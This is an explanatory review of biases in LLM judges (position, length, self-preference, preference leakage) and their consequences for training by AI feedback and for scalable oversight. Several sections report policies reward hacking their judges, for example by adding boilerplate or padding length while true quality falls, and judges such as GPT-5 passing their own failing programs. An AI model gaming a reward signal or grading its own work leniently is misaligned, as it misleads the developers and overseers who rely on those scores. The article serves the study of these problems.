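# What bias in LLM judges implies for training and overseeing AI with AI feedback

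## How AI feedback trains a model and where a judge's bias can enter

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate finished models and also to train models, with the judge's verdicts replacing human ratings as the signal a model learns from. Verdicts used this way are called AI feedback. The model that learns from them is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

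Researchers began to worry about judging and training with the same kind of model at about the time they started grading text with GPT-4. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) described a method for having GPT-4 score summaries and dialogue, and tested whether it favoured machine-written text. The test used news articles summarised by both freelance writers and GPT-3.5, with existing human judgements of which summary was better. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score, even among the articles where people preferred the human version. The researchers offered two possible explanations. The first was that good summaries are hard to rank, since the human judges themselves barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement). The second was that the model may apply the same idea of a good summary when it writes and when it grades. In that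 case, they warned, using the scores as a reward could make language models reinforce themselves, leading to "over-fitting of the LLMs to their own evaluation criteria". They called the analysis preliminary and did not train a model on GPT-4's scores.

The preference in that experiment is one of three biases that recur in the literature, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supplied their usual definitions. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two. Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers that are no better. Self-preference, which that paper calls self-enhancement bias, is a tendency to favour the judge's own answers. Self-preference does harm only when the judge's own answer is worse, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own work. *PRIMEAPE*, a multilingual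 benchmark from November 2026, still finds position and length bias in newer models.

### Constitutional AI

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) modifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score individual answers. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes answers, and training makes it more likely to produce ones that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point.

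*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of the human labour in this scheme with a short list of written principles. The method, developed at Anthropic, has two stages. The first begins with an assistant that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The researchers give it a prompt that invites a harmful reply, let it reply, and then instruct it to criticise the reply in light of a principle and rewrite it. They repeat the critique and revision several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a set of 16. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised replies, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful. This stage can pass on the assistant's own notion of harm and habits of phrasing, but not position bias, because no judge compares two answers.

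In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the judge, receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the two letters as the label, which is called a soft label. A label of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B trains the reward model to rate A as probably, not certainly, better. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before choosing, the reasoning usually committed it to one option and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The policy then learned to give more extreme responses, so they clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

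The AI labels covered only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model, which they call a preference model, on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The first well-known case of AI feedback therefore still relied on people to judge whether answers were helpful. Reinforcement learning then started from the same fine-tuned model that had written the answer pairs.

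### RLAIF with and without a reward model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) also replaces the human labels for helpfulness with AI labels. The judge is PaLM 2, with no special training for judging. Its prompt contains instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and ends where the number of the preferred answer should come next. The researchers take the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. They found position bias in their judges, especially the smaller ones, so they present every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the two results to get a soft label. A reward model learns to reproduce these labels, and the policy trains against the reward model.

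Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on AI labels amounts to distillation, which means copying one model's behaviour into another. The reward model will therefore tend to copy the judge's biases too. In their impact statement, they warn that biases may pass from the judge into the labels and that the trained policy may amplify them.

Their second method, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model because it goes stale. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's answers drift away from those as it trains. In direct RLAIF, the judge instead rates each new answer individually from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each. A judge that gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8 returns 7.1, which is rescaled to a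 range from −1 to 1 and used as the reward. G-Eval computes its scores by the same weighted average. For the helpfulness task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, which is close to the arrangement that Liu, Iter and colleagues had warned about a year earlier.

AI feedback has since become ordinary. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLAIF as a default method and says a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Judges now commonly write out their reasoning before they choose, and many score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic's current constitution is still used in training, including to rank responses. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes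 human data as high-noise and low-bias, and AI data as low-noise and high-bias. Collecting many labels averages out noise but does not by itself remove bias, so it matters a good deal which of a judge's biases carry over into the trained policy's behaviour.

### Which biases cancel

Much of the evidence about judges comes from static tests, in which a judge rates a fixed set of answers and nobody trains a model on the verdicts. A bias that shows up in such a test need not carry over to training. To see why, it helps to write a judge's preference as a sum. The log-odds of a verdict are the logarithm of the probability that the judge picks A divided by the probability that it picks B. Zero means an even chance, 1 means a probability of 0.73, and −1 means 0.27. For a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, a simple model is:

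log-odds of A over B = quality difference + style difference + length difference ± position term

Each difference is A's value minus B's, scaled by how much it affects the judge. The position term is added when A comes first and subtracted when B does. Real judges are more complicated, but statisticians fit them with models of much the same form. *Skewed Score* (2025) models a judge's log-odds using the pair of models under comparison, the identity of the judge and the difference in length. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate position term for each judge by showing it the same pair in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found some judges that prefer longer answers and one that prefers shorter ones, so the length term can take either sign.

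Suppose the judge also gives a fixed bonus to any answer it wrote itself. A test of self-preference shows the full bonus because it compares the judge's own answers with someone else's. In RLAIF, both answers usually come from the same policy, so both or neither get the bonus and it adds nothing to the difference between them. The bonus also cancels when a reward model is fitted to these comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every answer's reward leaves the fit unchanged. Direct RLAIF has no pairs, but the learning rule that Lee and colleagues use subtracts from each reward an estimate of what the policy can expect on that prompt, and raising every reward by the same amount raises that estimate too.

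This makes the G-Eval finding less relevant to RLAIF, but not irrelevant. GPT-4 was choosing between human and machine prose, and in RLAIF no human prose competes with the policy's answers. But Liu, Iter and colleagues suspected that the bias came from a shared set of criteria, and criteria apply to each answer separately. Among ten answers from one policy, some will have more of the phrasing or structure that the judge favors, and those will win. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style as one of the factors behind self-preference. To the extent that this is right, self-preference is part of the style term and does not cancel. It is not just a preference for length, since *Play Favorites* (2025) included length as a separate term and the estimates of self-preference hardly changed.

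The judge also sometimes compares answers from different writers, and a bias towards one writer can still change the result. The summary pairs that Lee and colleagues labelled came from an older OpenAI dataset, and the two summaries in a pair were often written by different policies. Lee and colleagues also chose which version of a trained policy to keep partly by having an off-the-shelf model judge each version's answers against the untrained policy's.

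### Position against length

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders can correct for position bias but not for verbosity bias. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that answer A is better than answer B, which adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge picks A. The answers match in style and length, but position bias adds 1 to A's log-odds when A comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. With A first, the log-odds are 1.4 and the judge picks A with probability 0.80. With A second, they are −0.6 and the probability is 0.35. The average is 0.58, so A correctly wins. Now suppose B is longer, and the judge's preference for length lowers A's log-odds by 0.6 in both orders. A's advantage of 0.4 becomes a disadvantage of 0.2, and the worse answer wins even after averaging.

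| Illustrative case | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 0.4, equal length | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| A better by 0.4, B's extra length worth 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

In this model, averaging over both orders always gives the winner that the judge would have picked without position bias, however large the position term is. But a larger term makes the label less informative. With a position term of 5 instead of 1, the average in the first case falls to 0.503, which gives the reward model almost no information. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) accordingly treats position bias as relatively easy to deal with. Even without the second query, position bias would mostly add noise as long as the order of the answers is random, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and cannot represent whether that answer came first.

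Swapping the order doesn't correct a judge's length bias, since B is equally long in either position. It can also lower accuracy. In the second row of the table, a judge that sees only one order picks A whenever A comes first, so it is right about half the time. Averaging the two orders makes it wrong every time. This may be why *Judging the Judges* found that swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges on a set of adversarial pairs, while other data showed no such harm. Position bias may have sometimes led those judges to the right answer despite a worse error, and swapping removed that effect.

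In a static test, verbosity bias can do damage only on pairs where the worse answer is longer, and the test set fixes the number of such pairs. During training, however, the policy can make its answers longer. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the general problem that optimisation will steer a policy towards the answers a reward model overrates, even if the model is accurate on average over the answers it learned from. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers stagnates or falls. A static test may therefore understate the danger of a modest bias towards length. It may also overstate the danger of self-preference, because a fixed bonus for the policy's own answers cancels out in training.

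### Why oversight plans rely on AI judges

A bias of this kind is easiest to catch where people can read the answers and disagree with the judge. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided, such as a long proof or a large body of code. Most methods for this use an AI judge or assistant because people cannot do all the checking themselves. Bai and colleagues presented Constitutional AI partly as a step in this direction, which they called "scaling supervision". They said the supervisor's capability has to keep pace with that of the model it supervises, and the supervisor has to remain aligned with its designers' goals. They also conceded that the approach automates decisions further and may obscure them.

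A judge may be capable enough to follow a difficult argument and still give weight to its length. In debate, a well-known proposal for scalable oversight, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the same model played both sides, and the researchers noted that self-preference was therefore not an issue, since any such bias would apply to both sides and cancel out. But their GPT-4-Turbo judge still leaned towards longer arguments over shorter and more truthful ones, and they had to correct for this separately. They could notice the bias because they already knew the answers to the questions they had set.

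## What tests of judges on their own have found

Researchers running static tests have paid most attention to self-preference, and much of their work responds to an early claim that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which summaries it had written and which were better. The models identified their own summaries more often than chance and tended to rate them higher.

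The link between self-recognition and self-preference could be a coincidence, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on a small number of examples of the recognition task, which made them much better at it, and fine-tuned other copies on different tasks. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognise one's own text, and the confounders they checked did not explain the relationship. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation alone, though fine-tuning can change a model in ways the researchers did not check. They called their findings initial evidence.

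The researchers thought the result mattered for training because reward modelling and Constitutional AI can use the same model to write answers and to judge them. A judge that recognises its own answers might score them higher for that reason rather than for their quality. In RLAIF, though, a fixed bonus for the policy's answers cancels out because every answer gets it, so recognition can change the outcome only if some of those answers are easier to recognise than others.

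### How much self-preference is earned

People disagree about which news summary is better, so summaries are a poor test of whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Each of eleven open models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents and saw every pair in both orders.

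Models that were better at solving a task also tended to be better at judging it, with a correlation of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Most of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. When exactly one answer in a pair was right and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time on MATH500, 84% on MMLU and 85% on MBPP+.

The problem is the cases where the judge was wrong and its opponent was right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 74% on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at math, did so only 30% of the time on MATH500. The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average of the rates against seven opponents, which were 100% for five of them, 53% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves, so some of the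 100% rates probably rest on a handful of problems.

Chen and colleagues draw a fairly hopeful lesson for scalable oversight. They argue that overseers can put more trust in a judge on the kinds of task it is known to solve, and send human reviewers to the kinds it struggles with. This is sensible where the judge's accuracy has been measured. It is harder to follow on tasks that nobody can check, because there is no record of the judge's failures.

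### Another model's wrong answer

The 86% may also reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a bias towards self. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may be unable to spot the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, they found other models whose answers had also lost to that opponent's, and had the judge compare those losing answers with the same winning one. Only the extra probability that the judge gives to its own losing answer than to the others counts as self-preference.

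Their accounting starts from three quantities. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer in those comparisons, and ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse. Then:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

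The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects its own answer. Suppose a judge has the better answer 80% of the time, picks it with probability 0.9 when it does, and picks its own answer with probability 0.6 when it doesn't. The first term is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the second is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the bias is the difference, 0.04. So a judge can have an overall bias near zero and still pick its own answer more often than not when that answer is worse. If the same judge picks other models' equally bad answers with probability 0.55, only 0.05 of its ILSP of 0.6 is related to authorship.

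Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 evaluation pairs, reproducing four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and of Chen. About 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 44% of their experiments the judge showed no bias towards itself or a bias against itself. A selection of their results shows how much the average conceals:

| Judge and task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over the control, in points | Cases |
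|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The smallest Qwen model performs close to chance. It picks its own worse answer half the time, and it would pick a worse answer from another source just as often. The 32-billion-parameter model makes far fewer mistakes, but more than half of its tendency to pick its own worse answer is specific to its own work. On MMLU, the excess error on a model's own answers rises steadily with size in the Qwen family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The MATH500 figure for the largest model is based on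 20 cases, too few to be convincing alone, but the open-ended instructions, with hundreds of cases per judge, show a similar rise with size.

The headline 10% comes from averaging percentage reductions over combinations of judge and task, so judges that came out biased against themselves offset those biased in their own favour, and a test with 20 cases counts as much as one with 2,000. It would be a mistake to quote 10% for a large, capable judge, since for Qwen2.5-72B between 31% and 40% of the measured effect survives the control, depending on the task.

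The summarisation result is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. With the control in place, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones by roughly 18 to 23 points. But the control summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in GPT-4's case. Two summaries can both lose to a third and still differ a lot in quality, which Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the method on subjective tasks. GPT-4 may have favoured the newer models' losing summaries because they were better than its own.

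### Whether reasoning first helps

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before the verdict. On MATH500, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 71% to 56% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and to 35% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version trained to produce long reasoning. The improvement was smaller on MMLU.

Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit of reasoning inconsistent once the control is in place. Their tables support this mainly on MATH500, where the excess for Qwen2.5-14B rose from about −3 points without reasoning to 18 with it. On MMLU, the excess fell for all five judges they tested with and without reasoning. The runs with reasoning covered many more cases than those without, so the comparison is only rough evidence for or against a benefit.

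The two findings are compatible. Reasoning can make a judge better at the task, which reduces wrong verdicts of every kind, without changing any extra leniency it shows toward its own work. The reduction in wrong verdicts is still useful to someone using the verdicts as a training signal.

### Newer judges and other controls

Most of the judges in that dispute are now old, but Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 more recent ones on 100 everyday prompts in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equal one in both orders of presentation. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

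Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 0.31. At the other end of the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Seven judges failed a basic test of telling good answers from bad, and Yang and colleagues regard their bias scores as meaningless. Of the 13 that passed, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' and three did neither.

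This design doesn't meet Roytburg's control. Either answer in a baseline pair can serve as the designated one, so the baseline mostly measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. Subtracting the baseline corrects for indecision. Yang and colleagues' claim that it also removes general preferences for length and style seems too strong, because a judge that likes tidy lists, and writes them, will beat the baseline even if it can't tell which answer is its own. The pairs counted as equal may not be quite equal either, as the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin for calling answers equal.

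Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to the control and find a larger effect. Their judges checked answers against a rubric, one criterion at a time. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a hidden test, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it, which can be checked by running the program. They compared each judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed tests it marks as passed, on its own programs and on those of unrelated models.

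GPT-5 accepted 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38%. Its rate averaged 1.9% for programs by other companies' models, so the rate for its own was 20 times as high. The ratio was 6 for GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, and about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 1.7.

GPT-5's apparent leniency towards itself could again reflect difficulty, because a strong model fails only the hard tests and its mistakes may be subtle. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time on tests that both models' programs failed. GPT-5 was still 7 times as lenient towards itself as towards GPT-oss-120B, 5 times as lenient as towards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 times as lenient as towards Qwen 3 235B. The design is close to Roytburg's, but it covers one judge and between 209 and 247 tests per rival. Two programs can also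 fail the same test for different reasons, one of them easier to see. And since a single misread program can fail many tests, the cases are less independent than their number suggests. Still, even the low end of the reported ranges is a threefold difference, which is hard to attribute entirely to subtler bugs.

On HealthBench, whose criteria for medical conversations are often subjective, the same comparison gave ratios of only 1.3 to 1.5. Even so, GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, relative to its general leniency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant self-preference there, although it favoured itself on code and favoured other models in Yang's test. A judge's self-preference on one task evidently does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

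Pombal and colleagues also tested the recognition hypothesis. They asked nine open models whether they had written each answer, then separated the answers each model recognised as its own from those it did not. On LiveCodeBench, the judges were 1.88 times as lenient towards their recognised work as towards other models' work, but only 0.72 times as lenient towards their unrecognised work. The gap was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. The researchers did not manipulate recognition, so the gap may reflect other differences between recognised and unrecognised programs. But if the pattern holds, the bonus a model gives its own work varies from answer to answer, so it would not cancel out when those answers compete with one another in training.

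### Bias or incompetence

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that efforts to suppress self-preference may often address the wrong problem. A judge that errs because a question is too hard for it needs to be more capable, and stopping it from recognizing its own answers would help little. This is persuasive advice for repairing a judge, but it is less reassuring for anyone training a model on the judge's verdicts. Rewarding a wrong answer has the same effect on the policy whether the judge erred from bias or lack of ability. When the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge is likely to be weak on every question the policy gets wrong.

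Pass-or-fail verdicts make this worse because a lenient judge cannot raise the score of a program it would already pass. Its leniency helps only programs it would otherwise have failed, which shrinks the gap between the scores of right and wrong programs. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking for reward models of this kind, but they did not train a model to test this.

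Using several judges helps. When five judges from different companies voted on GPT-5's programs, the ratio fell from 20 to 4. It stayed above 1 partly because the judges tended to accept the same failures. Errors shared between models are also a separate problem for oversight.

### Position, length and style

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several biases in the same set of judges and found that bias towards a style of presentation was the largest. Position bias was at most 0.04 for any judge, and length bias went in either direction. The style bias matters for training because a policy can adopt a style far more easily than it can become more accurate.

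Weak judges can have severe position bias on close decisions even when average bias is small. Yang's baseline comparisons were between answers of nearly equal quality. Llama-3.2-3B chose the designated answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, compared with about 40% for steadier judges, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order. Two answers from one policy are often close in quality, so a small judge used for RLAIF may often produce labels near 50–50 once the two orders are averaged.

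Self-preference also varies with length. Pombal and colleagues sorted each judge's own programs by length and pooled the results. In the shortest quarter, the judges were slightly stricter with their own programs than with others' (a ratio of 0.90). In the longest quarter, the ratio was 5.3. The researchers suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate. Training a policy with such a judge would encourage long programs even if the judge did not favor length itself, because the judge would be more likely to miss mistakes in them.

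### Benchmarks for reward models

These studies each isolate a particular bias, but developers choosing a reward model more often consult a general accuracy score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used source of such scores. It contains chat, safety and reasoning prompts, each with two answers, one verifiably better than the other because, for example, the other has a factual error or a bug. A reward model gets a point when it rates the better answer higher, so guessing scores 50% on average.

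*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. Most of its prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. It also uses new prompts written by people instead of items from existing benchmarks. Both are static tests, and neither gives separate figures for self-preference, position bias or length bias.

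Malik and colleagues checked whether the scores predict results in use. The scores were good predictors for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model picks one, but much less reliable for reinforcement learning. A reward model with a high score could still produce a disappointing policy if the two had been built from different base models.

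## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's verdicts

Testing whether a policy picks up its judge's biases requires training it on the judge's verdicts and examining its answers. In the first large experiments of this kind, people graded the trained policies. Those experiments remain the main evidence that AI feedback works.

### What human raters preferred

To evaluate Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with two models and pick the better reply at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the policy trained on AI harmlessness labels was rated less harmful than the one trained on human labels.

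The comparison slightly disadvantaged the policy trained on human labels. Those labels came from a period when the instructions asked only for the more harmless reply, which tended to reward evasion. For the final test, the researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The workers were therefore marking down the policy for evasiveness that its labels had probably taught it.

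Bai and colleagues also described an early case of reward hacking. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and found that drawing on all 16 principles and using soft labels also helped. They judged some of these improvements only by reading samples.

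Lee and colleagues made the more direct comparison between AI and human labels. Their baseline was the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started, and human raters compared the policies' answers. RLAIF and RLHF policies both wrote longer summaries than the baseline (164 and 161 characters on average, against 132), so the researchers also estimated the results for summaries of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used its prediction for a ratio of 1.

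| Human ratings | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries: RLAIF with a judge of the policy's size preferred to baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: direct RLAIF preferred to baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
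| Harmless dialogue: RLAIF answers rated harmless | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLHF answers rated harmless | 76% | 78% |

AI labels did about as well as human labels on the first two tasks and better on harmlessness. But correcting for length cuts RLAIF's win rate against the baseline on summaries from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. Longer summaries may really be better because they cover more of the post, or both kinds of feedback may have taught the policy to write at a length that raters like. The regression cannot separate these explanations, and neither can human raters if they share the judge's preference for length.

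The smaller judge, PaLM 2 XS, which was the same size as the policy, did much worse than the large judge on static tests. It agreed with human preferences on summaries 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large judge, and it picked the same position after the answers swapped places in 56% of pairs, against 18%. Yet the policy trained on its labels did nearly as well as the one trained on the large judge's labels, and equally well after the length correction. This is roughly what one would expect if averaging the two orders turns position bias into weak labels without pushing the policy in any particular direction.

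Reward-model accuracy was an unreliable guide to policy quality too. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models to score summaries, each on AI labels from a different judging prompt. The reward models matched human preferences 77.9% and 74.2% of the time, and the less accurate one produced the better policy.

These experiments used older models, from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers did not repeat the process by letting a trained policy judge its successor. Lee and colleagues also used a penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, read samples before choosing which version to keep, and, before raters saw the summaries, removed stray symbols that they suspected were reward hacking. These precautions are sensible, but they make the experiment a weak test of what a policy does when it optimises hard against a judge. The experiment also used short texts that people could read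 and assess.

### Whether the judging deserves the credit

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open models learned first by imitating GPT-3.5's answers and then from GPT-4's verdicts. Some of the improvement in the second step might come simply from switching to a stronger model. To test this, they fine-tuned several base models directly on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts.

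RLAIF improved most of the models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 points in win rate. But training only on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the full RLAIF procedure for every base model. When the first step of RLAIF also used GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

A small simulation offers one explanation. It has 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and a student whose answers cluster around the 40th. Training on feedback can only reinforce answers the student produces, so the student improves but rarely reaches the teacher's level, which it would reach directly by imitating the teacher.

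Sharma and colleagues were careful not to conclude that AI feedback is useless, and their account makes one of Lee's results hard to explain. In the direct RLAIF experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so there was no stronger teacher, yet human raters still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A developer whose model is already the best available also can't improve it by imitating a stronger one.

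A further problem with the evidence for imitation is that GPT-4 did the grading. Sharma and colleagues used it both to give feedback and to evaluate the results, reasoning that this would favour RLAIF. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think this choice favoured imitation more.

"Preference leakage" occurs when a judge favours a model because that model learned from the judge or a related model. In the study that introduced the term, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate student model was trained on each set of answers, and the three original models then judged the students against one another. For a pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its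 own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is not universal. The effect also appeared with judges related to the teachers. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

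Those students had imitated their teachers' text. Li and colleagues also trained students on their teachers' verdicts about pairs of the students' own answers, which is much closer to RLAIF. The score fell to 5.2%, which in the symmetrical case corresponds to a win rate of about 53% under the student's own judge, compared with 62% for imitation. Leakage could therefore explain part of imitation's success in Sharma's experiments, although the two teams used different models and neither had people rate the models it trained.

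The leakage seems to happen through style. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, and their accuracy never exceeded 53.2%. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (they had to use a newer Gemini judge for this test). So a judge can favour its own writing style without recognising it.

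### Training until the judge fails

Unlike these studies, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed a policy as it optimised increasingly hard against its judge. The team, from Meta and Yale, used scores from 0 to 9 given by a reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores on about 164,000 examples.

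Some of these judges gave a score straight away, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges first on the reference judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference score. Three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, served as policies. For each prompt a policy wrote eight answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The researchers trained each policy for up to 1,200 steps and tracked how both judges scored its answers to 1,000 new prompts.

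Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge first rose and then fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the fall, though a larger judge delayed it and allowed a higher peak.

Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges followed a different course. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and stayed high. The judges' agreement with the reference judge on a static test (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) would not have predicted this:

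| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | How the reference judge rated the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, distilled first | 85.94 | High scores |
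| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, distilled first | 89.34 | High scores |

With rubrics written by the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained on it still failed. Two reasoning judges with almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, led to opposite results. Distillation alone was not enough, since policies trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also got worse, though less severely. Policies did worse with judges that had learned from shorter reasoning.

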